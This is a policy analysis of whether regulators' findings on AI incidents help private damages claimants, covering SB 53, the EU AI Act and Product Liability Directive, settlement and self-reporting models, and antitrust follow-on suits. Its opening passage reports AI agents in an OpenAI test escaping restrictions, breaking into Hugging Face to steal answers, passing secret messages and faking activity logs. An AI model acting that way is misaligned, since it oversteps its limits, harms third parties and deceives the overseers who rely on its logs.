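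The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which might count as deceiving their developer. Alternatively, they might have been using every available means to finish the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, later reported that outside investigators found the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs is much closer to the ordinary meaning of deception, so this part of the definition is easier to satisfy now than in July.

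Commentators disagree about whether SB 53's exception for evaluations covers OpenAI's test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the statute better, because the exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

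The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage, and most improvements in a model's abilities increase its potential for harm to some degree. The statute does list unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control as catastrophic behaviour, but it also requires a link to mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Stealing test answers is far from causing either.

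California officials also concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report. At a legislative hearing on August 10, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He spoke before the investigators published their evidence about the logs in late August, and his answer would not bind a court.

OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). These would include conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information, which closely matches the Hugging Face break-in. Arnold and Llerena would go further and require reports of unexpected behaviour or safety failures before anyone is hurt. Under the present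 definition, a developer may never have had to report the incident a claimant is suing over.

### Who can make a finding

Filing a report does not automatically lead to a finding. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports and, from January 1, 2027, publish an annual summary that combines them and names no one. SB 53 gives the office no power to fine developers or rule that they broke the law. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, and must do so in court.

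A finding under SB 53 would therefore have to be a court judgment, and a settlement might produce no finding. The Illinois amendment lets the emergency agency impose penalties after a hearing, but only over registration statements and fees, and a finding that a developer filed its registration late would do little to help someone injured by a chatbot.

The low maximum penalties could also make a judgment less useful to later claimants. A developer with billions in revenue could argue that a later court should refuse issue preclusion because the developer had too little at stake in the first case. That argument would be weaker after a widely reported injury, when the company could foresee private suits.

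Regulators can also find fewer violations when a developer has promised little. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for safety disclosures. Instead, a large developer writes its own plan, called a frontier AI framework, and can be penalised for departing from it.

In September 2026, for example, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May, OpenAI had published a framework under which it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing tiers for any of them.

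OpenAI did assess the models under its older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra that policy's highest rating for hacking risk. According to the Midas Project, the older policy includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as explaining how its practices meet legal requirements. It had also denied a watchdog's earlier allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, which Fortune (2026) reported in February.

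If OpenAI's framework does commit it to assigning tiers, its explanation will be hard to reconcile with SB 53, which requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. But if a court counted three violations and imposed the maximum penalty for each, OpenAI would pay only $3 million. A private claimant could use the judgment to show that OpenAI skipped a promised assessment, but would still have to prove that the assessment would have prevented the injury.

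California's attorney general has concentrated publicly on the Hugging Face break-in. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a formal demand for information from OpenAI in late September and said his office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law. The attorney general sued OpenAI in mid-November. The department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms the public at large. A judgment on such claims could give private claimants a finding to use even if nobody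 proved a breach of SB 53.

### What claimants can read, and whether they can sue

All three laws exempt critical safety incident reports from public-records requests, so the daughter of the man who died could not get one by writing to the state. But the exemption does not by itself stop a judge from ordering the developer to produce its own copy in a lawsuit, and SB 53 has no rule that keeps a report out of evidence.

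A report may also contain very little, since SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on carrying out the California law, Ziosi (2026) argues that the state needs to make sure government gets enough information about serious incidents. Even a short report could help a claimant by showing when the company knew about a problem.

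The documents developers must publish may be more useful. They include the framework and a report on each new frontier model, in which large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A claimant can compare what the company promised with what it did. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details but must keep the full versions for five years, so a judge could order their release long after the model came out.

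Illinois's May amendment requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028 and to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements. Because the auditor is a private firm, the report is not a regulator's finding, but it could save a claimant months of searching through internal documents.

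New York and Illinois expressly deny a private right of action. California's SB 53 lets employees sue a developer that punishes them for reporting dangers, but it does not address suits by injured members of the public. Some claimants might be able to use California's unfair competition law, which lets people who have lost money or property sue over business practices that break other laws. That law mainly offers repayment and court orders, so it would not compensate the daughter for her father's death. The developer could also argue that lawmakers deliberately left enforcement to the attorney general.

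Victims can still bring ordinary negligence claims, because all three laws preserve rights and remedies under other laws. Victims could offer the developer's breach of the AI law as evidence of carelessness, although some judges might see this as a way around the legislature's refusal to allow private suits over such breaches. New York's law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone or something else caused the harm.

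### Incident reports under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the act describes as having systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The duty took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to €300 million, far more than the American laws allow.

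A serious incident includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. One death is enough, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, also gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. That could cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, although the act's duties apply to models on the EU market and OpenAI had not released one of the two models involved.

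Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or built into certain medical devices. Providers must report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. They must also investigate. Until they have told the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. This restriction would help later claimants, because a developer's first response to a dangerous fault is often to change the software.

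Article 73 will have little practical effect for some time. It formally began to apply on August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main rules on high-risk systems, including the rules defining which systems count as high-risk. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most incident reports for medical devices will still fall under the separate medical-device rules.

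Article 78 of the EU AI Act, in force since August 2025, requires authorities to protect confidential information they obtain under the act, including trade secrets and source code. Like the American exemptions, it limits what officials may release but does not give developers a general right to withhold their own records from a court. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it, so an incident report filed in Brussels could reach an American regulator without becoming public.

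The AI Act does not itself give victims a claim for damages. People can complain to a national authority, and since August 2026 approved consumer organisations have been able to bring representative actions (suits on behalf of many consumers) over breaches of the act. These suits can seek compensation only if another law entitles the consumers to it. A final decision that the company broke the rules can serve as evidence, but the judge decides how much weight to give it. The AI Act has no equivalent of the competition rule that forbids national courts to contradict the Commission.

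### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The new Product Liability Directive matters more than the AI Act for people injured by AI. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them harm, but they do not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Only individuals can claim, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and loss of personal data files.

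Suppose Calder released its update in the EU in 2027 and the daughter lived there. Several rules would make her claim easier to prove:

- Once she showed that her claim was plausible, the court could order Calder to disclose relevant evidence. If Calder refused, the court would presume that the chatbot was defective.
- The court would also presume a defect if she showed that the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. A regulator's finding about the missing dosage tests could help her do so.
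- If the chatbot was defective and the injury was typical of such a defect, the court would presume that one caused the other. Serious bleeding is a typical result of taking too much of a blood thinner.
- If technical complexity still made proof excessively difficult, the court could presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she showed they were likely.

Calder could rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by proving that her father never followed the chatbot's advice. But the directive makes it easier to prove causation, which a finding of fault usually does not establish. When deciding whether a product was defective, the court must also consider any recall or other safety intervention by a regulator. The intervention is not conclusive, so it carries less weight than an infringement decision in EU competition law.

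Two uncertainties could limit these benefits for AI claimants. The presumption based on a safety breach requires a safety rule that already applies, and the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems won't apply for at least another year. Until then, claimants would have to rely on other rules, such as those for medical devices. Calder might also argue that wrong dosing advice is information, which the directive's preamble excludes from the definition of a product. The daughter could answer that the fault lay in the software that produced the advice.

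In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on proving fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a developer's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 after concluding that agreement was unlikely. Someone who loses a job or a loan because of a faulty AI decision, but suffers no physical injury or property damage, therefore cannot use the new presumptions and must rely mainly on national law.

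### What a claimant could obtain and use

| Output | Can a claimant get it? | Use in a damages suit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and model reports published under US state laws | Yes, with some parts removed | Show what the developer promised and what risks it knew about |
| Critical safety incident report | Not through a public-records request, but a judge may order the developer to produce it | Can show what happened and when the developer knew |
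| A state's annual summary of incidents | Yes | Little, because it does not identify developers |
| Illinois audit report | Yes, in redacted form, once audits begin in 2028 | Can reveal departures from the law's requirements, but is not an official finding |
| Judgment won by a state attorney general | Usually | May stop the developer from contesting the breach, depending on state law |
| Serious incident report under the EU AI Act | Not normally from the authorities, but a court may order the developer to disclose it | Can show what happened and support a claim that the product was defective |
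| Final decision that a company broke the EU AI Act | Usually, if the authority publishes it | Evidence of the breach, and possible support for a presumption of defect |
| EU product recall or safety order | Usually | The court must consider it when deciding whether the product was defective |
| Developer's internal test records in an EU product claim | Yes, if the claim is plausible and the request proportionate | Can prove the defect, and a refusal to disclose them leads the court to presume one |

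## Economic models of settlement, deterrence and self-reporting

Legal rules determine how much a regulator's finding helps a claimant prove. What each side expects to happen next determines how much the company then pays and whether it becomes more careful or more secretive. Economists have modelled these choices. The figures below are illustrations, not estimates, but they show which quantities a finding would and would not change.

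### The settlement range

A trial costs both sides money, so both can gain by settling. In the standard model, each side compares a settlement offer with what it expects from a trial. The claimant accepts no less than the expected award minus her trial costs, and the defendant pays no more than the expected award plus its own. The settlement range is the set of amounts between those limits. *Litigation with Symmetric Bargaining and Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Friedman and Wittman, 2003) traces this model to work by Landes, Gould and Shavell.

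Suppose one of Calder's injured patients would receive $100,000 if she won at trial, and a trial would cost each side $10,000. Suppose also that a regulator's finding raises her chance of winning from 30 to 80 percent.

| | Expected award | Least the patient accepts | Most Calder pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the finding | $30,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| After the finding | $80,000 | $70,000 | $90,000 |

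If the two sides settle in the middle of the range, the finding raises the payment from $30,000 to $80,000.

A finding can also give value to a claim that had none. Victims have to spend money on a lawyer and on gathering facts before they can negotiate, and a defendant can ignore a threat to sue if the suit would lose the claimant money. In Shavell's (2026) model in *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare*, victims therefore pursue a claim only if the settlement would exceed their early costs and they would gain by going to trial once they had paid them.

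Shavell assumes that victims always win at trial, but the model can easily include the risk of losing. If expert witnesses raised the patient's trial costs to $40,000 and she had a 30 percent chance of winning $100,000, she would lose $10,000 on average by going to trial, so Calder could safely offer nothing. With an 80 percent chance, she would gain $40,000 on average, so Calder would have to negotiate.

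Cases go to trial when the two sides disagree too much about the likely result. According to *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* (Shavell 2003), there is an amount both sides would accept unless the claimant's estimate of the expected award exceeds the defendant's by more than their combined trial costs. With the original costs of $10,000 each, a patient who puts her chance of winning at 70 percent will settle for no less than $60,000. If Calder puts it at 30 percent, it will pay at most $40,000. A finding that brings both estimates close to 80 percent makes settlement possible, though the two sides may still disagree about causation.

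### Why companies settle early and claimants wait

Calder would rather pay $30,000 than $80,000, so it has a reason to settle before the regulator decides. Whether settling early saves money depends on what the patient knows. If both sides expect an even chance of a finding, her chance of winning averages 55 percent and the settlement range runs from $45,000 to $65,000. That range already reflects the possible finding, so Calder gains nothing on average by settling early.

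Calder does gain from settling if it knows more than the patient does. It knows that it skipped the dosage tests, so it may think a finding against it is almost certain. A patient who has not heard about the investigation may still put her chance of winning at 30 percent and accept anything above $20,000. An offer of $45,000 would look generous to her and would save Calder about $35,000.

A consent order without an admission can save Calder money even if everyone has the same information. Across sixty such claims, the finding would add $3 million (60 × $50,000) to Calder's settlements. If a consent order left the patients' chances at 30 percent, Calder would accept a fine up to $3 million higher in exchange for it. That is three times SB 53's maximum penalty for a violation, so a developer could care more about a finding's effect on private suits than about the penalty.

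Claimants have the opposite incentive. Harker and Hviid (2006), in *Competition Law Enforcement*, model a firm that has evidence of a competition violation and can either bring a stand-alone suit at once or give the evidence to the authority and bring a follow-on suit later. In their model, a finding of a violation guarantees that the follow-on suit succeeds, while a decision in the defendant's favour rules one out. The firm also values money less the later it arrives.

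Their formula can be applied to a hypothetical £100,000 claim in a country where the loser pays both sides' costs. The claimant has a 50 percent chance of winning a stand-alone suit, and the authority has a 60 percent chance of finding a violation. The two sides' combined costs are £20,000 in a stand-alone suit and £10,000 in a follow-on suit, and money loses a tenth of its value with each year of delay. If the two sides split the savings from settling, a stand-alone suit that takes two years is worth £40,500 to the claimant today. Waiting for the authority is worth about £45,900 if the whole process takes three years, but only about £37,200 if it takes five.

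Harker and Hviid conclude that claimants will usually wait for a regulator's finding unless suing without one is much quicker. Cartel victims have especially good reason to wait, because the competition authority can raid offices and offer leniency in return for evidence. People harmed by an AI system are in a similar position if the proof is in the developer's test records.

Some claimants sue early anyway, because of a time limit or, in the United States, because the first law firm to sue is well placed to lead a class action. They can still refuse to settle until the regulator has finished.

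### How liability and regulation affect care

Larger settlements improve safety only if companies expect them when deciding how careful to be. In the 1984 model by Shavell, a company chooses how much to spend on care, *x*. More care lowers the probability of an accident, *p(x)*. If an accident causes harm *h*, victims sue with probability *q*, and the company pays either the full harm or all its assets, *y*, whichever is less. It therefore chooses the level of care that minimises

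*x* + *p(x)* × *q* × min(*h*, *y*).

The best level of spending on care for society minimises *x* + *p(x)* × *h*, where *x* is the amount spent, *p(x)* is the probability of harm at that level of spending, and *h* is the size of the harm. The company chooses this level only if victims always sue and it can pay damages in full. Otherwise it spends too little on care.

A regulator can instead require a minimum level of care. In Shavell's model, the regulator does not know how much harm each company could cause, so it must set one standard for all. That standard requires too much care from the safer companies and too little from the more dangerous ones. Adding liability helps because the prospect of paying damages leads the more dangerous companies to exceed the standard. The regulator can then set a lower standard, which costs the safer companies less.

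Shavell illustrates this with companies whose accidents would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Under regulation alone, the best standard would require each company to spend $86.12 on care.

| Assets | Chance of suit | Best standard when combined with liability | Companies that take more care because of the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
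| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that would cause less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | All of them |

With assets of $60,000 and a 50 percent chance of suit, liability adds nothing, because no company does more than the standard requires.

Lawsuits over AI harms may already have a low chance of success. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI harms are difficult to trace to specific design choices, and that developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility.

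Giving victims a reason to sue can reduce accidents more than raising the cost of each suit to the company. In one example in Shavell's 2026 article, companies take no care if victims have no reason to sue, and the probability of an accident is 50 percent. If victims sue and settle for $90,000, companies spend about $2,021 on care, and the probability falls to 2.4 percent. If every case went to trial at a cost to the company of $140,000, companies would spend $2,546, and the probability would be 1.9 percent. This pattern depends on Shavell's assumption that the first dollars spent on care reduce the risk most.

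Real companies may respond less to liability than the models predict. In 2003, Shavell wrote that there was surprisingly little research on whether product liability reduces accidents, and cited a study that found no effect of litigation on injury or death rates. One possible reason is that companies lose customers when their products hurt people, so they have an incentive to be careful even without lawsuits.

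### When fines and damages deter too much

In these models, a company takes the right amount of care if it expects to pay for all the harm it causes. If it sometimes escapes payment, it must pay more than the harm when it does pay. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that the ideal fine is the harm divided by the probability of having to pay, if the company can afford that amount.

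Fines and damages complement each other as long as their expected total is less than the harm. Suppose a developer causes $100 million of harm and can afford to pay for all of it. If victims have a 40 percent chance of winning, its expected damages are $40 million, and a fine with an expected cost of $60 million would make up the difference. If the regulator's findings raised the victims' chance to 80 percent, expected damages would rise to $80 million. Unless the regulator reduced the fine, the developer would expect to pay $140 million, which is $40 million more than the harm.

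Some of that extra $40 million may be justified. Shavell argues that a liable company should also cover the legal costs that its conduct creates for victims and the state. If $10,000 of harm leads to $3,000 of legal costs for the victim and $1,000 for the state, the company should pay $14,000 in total.

Excessive total liability does little harm if companies can avoid it by following a clear rule. Calder, for example, could run the tests and owe nothing. It does more harm when careful companies cannot be sure of escaping liability. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that court errors make litigation unpredictable, which discourages companies from innovating or entering a market. They suggest that compliance with safety standards should reduce penalties in some situations and rule out liability suits in others. A binding finding could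 make errors more harmful, because one mistake could affect all sixty suits against Calder.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a similar exchange for AI. Developers that joined an oversight scheme would be protected from ordinary injury suits over users' misuse of their models. These developers would still be liable under statutes and for harm from their own use of the models. One version would limit the protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million of property damage.

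Regulators may also change how they enforce the law when private suits become common. In *Private citizen suits and public enforcement*, a study of US environmental law, Langpap and Shimshack (2010) found that private suits increased public monitoring but reduced public penalties. If AI regulators responded the same way, damages would partly replace fines.

### Companies that cannot pay

Calder can pay at most $50 million, and neither a regulator's finding nor a fine can raise that limit. If Calder already owes more than $50 million in damages and the government collects a $10 million fine first, only $40 million is left for victims.

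Safety rules can make a company take care even if it could not pay damages. *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Schmitz, 2000) shows that combining rules with liability can be worthwhile simply because some companies are richer than others. The rules set a minimum level of care for poorer companies, and liability gives richer ones a reason to do more.

Holding a wealthier party responsible may also help. Pommey (2026) models firms in which one party hires another to prevent accidents, or two share the task, and finds that whom the regulator penalises matters if some of the parties cannot pay in full. If Calder had built its chatbot on a wealthier developer's model and both were at fault, a finding against both would probably deter more than a finding against Calder alone.

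Compulsory insurance would make an insurer's money available to pay claims against a developer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, describes liability as operating through insurance in practice. If findings made claims more expensive, insurers could charge careless developers more or require tests before covering them. Without such measures, insurance could weaken deterrence, because the insurer would bear the loss instead of the developer.

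### When self-reporting costs more than silence

Kaplow and Shavell ask when someone who has broken the law will report it. A company that reports itself pays a reduced fine, *r*. If it stays silent, the regulator catches it with probability *p* and imposes the full fine, *s*. The company reports if *r* is no more than *p* × *s*. The regulator can encourage reporting without weakening deterrence by setting *r* equal to *p* × *s*, because the company then expects to pay the same amount either way. The regulator also saves the cost of investigating companies that report.

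Their model has no private damages. To add them, let *D* be the damages, *a* the probability that the company pays them after a self-report, and *b* the probability that it pays them after the regulator catches it. The company now reports if

*r* + *a* × *D* ≤ *p* × (*s* + *b* × *D*).

Suppose Calder faces a $10 million fine if the regulator catches it and a $2 million fine if it reports itself. The chance of detection is 30 percent. Calder would have a 60 percent chance of having to pay $50 million in damages after a self-report and an 80 percent chance after detection. Assume that it can pay in full.

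| Expected cost | Report | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | $2 million | 30% × $10 million = $3 million |
| Damages | 60% × $50 million = $30 million | 30% × 80% × $50 million = $12 million |
| Total | $32 million | $15 million |

Calder would report if it considered only the fine. Once it also counts damages, staying silent saves it $17 million. Waiving the fine completely would not change its decision, because reporting would still cost $30 million.

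One remedy is to make damages less likely after a self-report. Cutting the chance of damages from 60 to 20 percent would lower the cost of reporting to $12 million, less than the cost of staying silent. Any chance below 26 percent would make reporting the less costly choice. Lawmakers could lower the chance by keeping self-reports confidential or barring their use in court.

Another remedy is to catch more of the companies that stay silent. Reporting would cost a company less than silence if the chance of detection were above 64 percent. At 70 percent, silence would cost $35 million on average. Regulators could instead fine silence more heavily, but at the original 30 percent chance of detection the fine would have to rise from $10 million to about $67 million. SB 53's penalties are far below that, though the maximum fine under the EU AI Act could exceed it for the largest developers.

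Cutting the chance of damages to 20 percent would lower Calder's expected cost of an incident from $15 million to $12 million, so it would have slightly less reason to prevent one. Better detection would raise the expected cost to $32 million, but the regulator would have to pay for more inspections.

Langpap (2008), in *Self-Reporting and Private Enforcement in Environmental Regulation*, shows that self-reports can make private suits more likely to succeed, which lets the regulator leave more enforcement to private parties. This saves public money only if companies keep reporting despite the suits.

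### What the example leaves out

The example leaves out reputation. Calder could lose customers by reporting itself, but it could lose more if a cover-up became known. Because the regulator would uncover a cover-up only 30 percent of the time, a discovered cover-up would have to do more than three times as much damage as a self-report for reputation to favour reporting.

It also treats the decision as a single event, whereas a developer may deal with the same regulator for years. A company that hides an incident may face closer inspection later, while one that reports may earn some trust. To offset the $17 million difference, being caught would have to cost Calder about $57 million in later losses. Cartel members have a further reason to report, because another member may do so first. A developer acting alone has no such partner, although an employee might inform on it.

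Reporting can reduce the harm. If an early report let hospitals warn patients, and this cut the damages to $20 million, reporting would cost Calder $14 million, slightly less than staying silent. But Calder might prevent much of the same harm by correcting the chatbot and warning its users without telling the regulator.

Finally, the example assumes that nobody sues unless Calder reports or the regulator catches it. If victims had more than about a 49 percent chance of discovering the harm and winning damages on their own in cases the regulator missed, reporting would cost Calder less than staying silent. Sixty people with serious bleeding are hard to overlook, so Calder might decide to report. A company whose hiring software wrongly rejected thousands of applicants would have less reason to report, because few of them would know they had a claim.

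## Studies of damages suits after antitrust enforcement

Economists assume in their models that a finding improves a claimant's chances and raises what a defendant will pay to settle. Antitrust researchers have collected evidence on both points for decades, mainly in the United States. Convicted cartels almost always face private suits, but the suits very rarely reach a final verdict, and victims usually recover less than they lost. It is much less clear how much of that recovery results from the government's finding.

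### How often government cases and private suits go together

Connor and Lande (2015), in *Not Treble Damages*, report that at least one private damages suit follows or accompanies virtually every US criminal cartel case. An earlier study by Connor of 130 private settlements found that every international cartel with a US criminal conviction had also faced a private suit.

Most private antitrust suits no longer follow a government case. In *Private Antitrust Enforcement*, Shughart (1990) reports that successful Justice Department prosecutions preceded 986 of the 1,456 private cases begun between 1946 and 1963, or about two-thirds. The number of private suits then rose from 228 in 1960 to 1,611 in 1977, growing far faster than the number of government cases.

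The Georgetown project gathered details of more than 2,350 private antitrust cases filed between 1973 and 1983. In 1986 Thomas Kauper and Edward Snyder used the data to compare suits that followed government action (follow-on suits) with those that did not (stand-alone suits). *Myths and Untold Stories* (Peyer, 2010) summarises their results. No more than 25 percent of the cases were follow-on suits. These involved more serious violations, brought in more money and settled more often. But stand-alone suits took no longer, and claimants who litigated them were no less successful.

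The largest recoveries are more likely to follow a government case. *Benefits From Private Antitrust Enforcement* (Lande and Davis, 2008) covers 40 large US cases that private claimants had won or settled since 1990, nearly all for $50 million or more. In 15 of them, no government action had come first. Those 15 recovered between $7.6 billion and $9.0 billion, almost half of the total.

The stand-alone share of the money depends heavily on the suits over a worldwide vitamins cartel, which recovered between $3.9 billion and $5.3 billion. Lande and Davis credit private lawyers with uncovering the cartel. Without these suits, the share falls to about 26 percent. *Toward an Empirical and Theoretical Assessment of Private Antitrust Enforcement* (Davis and Lande, 2013) added 20 more cases. About half of them had no earlier government action, but that half accounted for only 11 percent of the new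 money.

In Germany, by contrast, Peyer found that only eight of 368 private antitrust cases that courts decided between 2005 and 2007, or 2.2 percent, followed action by a competition authority. Three of the eight concerned cartels, and the others concerned abuse of market power in postal services and telecommunications.

Peyer's method partly explains the low figure. The data cover only cases that ended in a judgment, and a company that an authority has already found at fault has good reason to settle first. There were also few findings for lawsuits to follow. Germany's Federal Cartel Office completed 577 investigations in those three years but issued only 22 formal decisions imposing fines or ordering companies to stop the conduct. Finally, few claimants wanted compensation. Many asked the court to stop a practice or declare a contract void, which they could do without proving a loss.

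Follow-on suits make up a larger share when only damages claims are counted. A 2008 report for the European Commission, which Peyer also summarises, identified 96 damages actions across the EU that relied at least partly on EU competition law, and most were follow-on suits. People injured by an AI system will usually want money, so this count is a closer comparison than the German figure. All these counts predate the EU's 2014 damages directive and the trucks cartel litigation, so they are a poor guide to the number of suits today.

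### How suits end and how long they take

In the Georgetown data, 73 percent of private antitrust cases settled before trial. Claimants won 28 percent of those that reached a final judgment.

Cartel cases reach a final award even more rarely. Connor and Lande cite a search of US cases from 1890 to 2004 that found only 25 verdicts in which a court calculated a cartel's overcharge (the amount by which it had raised prices) and the result survived appeal. The Justice Department brought 2,569 criminal antitrust cases in the same period. Even if each had led to just one private suit, only about 1 percent of the suits would have ended in such a verdict, with the rest settling or failing.

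A settlement can still take years. Investors sued a group of private equity firms in December 2007 for colluding over company buyouts, and the last defendant settled in August 2014.

Kauper and Snyder's result on timing matters for claimants who are deciding whether to wait for a regulator. A follow-on suit may not be quicker than a stand-alone suit, because the parties still have to argue about who lost money and how much. If follow-on suits are no shorter, the regulator's entire investigation adds to the claimant's wait. In the £100,000 example based on Harker and Hviid's model, a stand-alone suit took two years. If the follow-on suit also took two years, waiting would leave the claimant better off only if the regulator finished within a little over two years.

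### How much of their loss victims recover

Connor and Lande measure recovery by dividing what a cartel's victims received by what the cartel overcharged them. For example, one cartel sold $495 million of lysine, an animal feed additive, in the United States between 1992 and 1995, and economists later put the overcharge at $80 million. Companies that bought directly from the cartel recovered $55 million, and buyers further down the supply chain recovered $27.5 million. Together they recovered 103 percent of the overcharge.

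Few victims do so well. Connor and Lande found the necessary figures for 71 cartels discovered since 1990, using only overcharge estimates from people with no stake in the litigation.

| Cartels | Measure | Share of overcharge recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All 71 | Median | 37% |
| All 71 | Average, counting each cartel equally | 66% |
| All 71 | Average, giving larger cartels more weight | 19% |
| 36 with earlier US criminal convictions | Median | 52% |
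| 36 with earlier US criminal convictions | Average, counting each cartel equally | 81% |

The law provides for triple damages, but the victims of 57 of the 71 cartels recovered less than they had lost. Only seven groups of victims recovered more than double their losses. The average recovery is well above the median because a few settlements were very large relative to losses, and the weighted average is low because victims of the biggest cartels recovered the smallest shares.

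Connor and Lande give several reasons why settlements are so low. Claimants accept less to avoid the risk of losing. Their lawyers pay the costs of a class action themselves and earn nothing if it fails, so a quick, modest settlement can suit them better than a long case. Defendants almost never owe interest for the years before judgment. Since a 1974 appeals court decision, judges reviewing a proposed class settlement have generally compared it with the claimants' actual loss, not the triple damages a verdict would bring.

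Victims probably fared somewhat worse than the figures indicate. The figures don't adjust for inflation between the overcharge and the payment, and they leave out cartels whose victims never sued.

### The settlements that followed United States v. Microsoft

In 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states accused Microsoft of illegally protecting its Windows monopoly, partly by suppressing Netscape's web browser. A judge ruled against the company in 2000, and an appeals court upheld the core of that ruling in 2001. The Justice Department then settled for limits on Microsoft's conduct, without a fine. Microsoft's competitors collected large sums from the company, according to the two studies by Lande and Davis.

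| Claimant | Payment by Microsoft |
|---|---|
| IBM | $775 million, plus $75 million in credit towards Microsoft software |
| Netscape | $750 million |
| Sun | $700 million |
| Novell | $536 million |
| RealNetworks | $478 million to $761 million |

These five settlements total $3.2 billion to $3.5 billion in cash. Consumers who had overpaid for software also brought class actions. In California they settled mainly for vouchers, which would cost Microsoft at most $1.1 billion. If nobody claimed the vouchers, $733 million in vouchers and technology support would go to the state's public schools.

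A company's liability exposure can therefore be very large even when the public penalty is nothing.

It is harder to say how much of the money resulted from the government's findings. Sun, Novell, IBM and RealNetworks all settled in 2004 or 2005, after an appeals court had narrowed the set of findings that Microsoft could no longer contest, so issue preclusion can't be the whole explanation. The trial had also put much evidence about Microsoft's conduct on the public record, and these claimants were big technology companies that could afford a long case.

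### The dispute over deterrence

Lande and Davis argue that private suits deter more antitrust violations than criminal prosecution does. Defendants in the 40 private cases they studied paid at least $18.0 billion, while criminal antitrust fines since 1990 came to $4.2 billion. Courts also imposed 428.6 years of prison sentences. Counting each year as a $5 million fine adds $2.1 billion, which brings the criminal total to about a third of the private total.

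With all 60 cases included and amounts converted to 2011 dollars, the total recovered in private suits rises to between $33.8 billion and $35.8 billion. Davis and Lande value the government's sanctions from 1990 to 2011 at $11.7 billion, this time counting a year in prison as $6 million. A year in prison would have to count as at least $40 million for the two totals to match.

These payments are a poor measure of what companies were deterred from doing. Crane (2009) argues in *Optimizing Private Antitrust Enforcement* that damages come too late to change behaviour, because the managers who planned the violation have usually left the company before it pays. A prison sentence falls on the manager personally, so converting prison years into dollars may miss what makes prison effective. Davis and Lande concede that when a private suit follows a Justice Department prosecution, the Department deserves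 some of the credit.

The recovery rates weaken the argument further. A cartel that repays 37 percent of its overcharge keeps almost two-thirds of it, before paying any fine. The private total is large mainly because the overcharges were very large. But these rates make it hard to argue that private damages alone punish cartels too heavily.

Other critics object to duplicated enforcement and to the lawyers' gains. Rosenberg and Sullivan (2006) argue in *Coordinating Private Class Action and Public Agency Enforcement of Antitrust Law* that public and private enforcers need a way to coordinate their effort and settlements, and propose that the enforcers act in sequence. Thomas Rosch, a former FTC commissioner, called class actions for triple damages "almost as scandalous as the price-fixing cartels" they usually concern.

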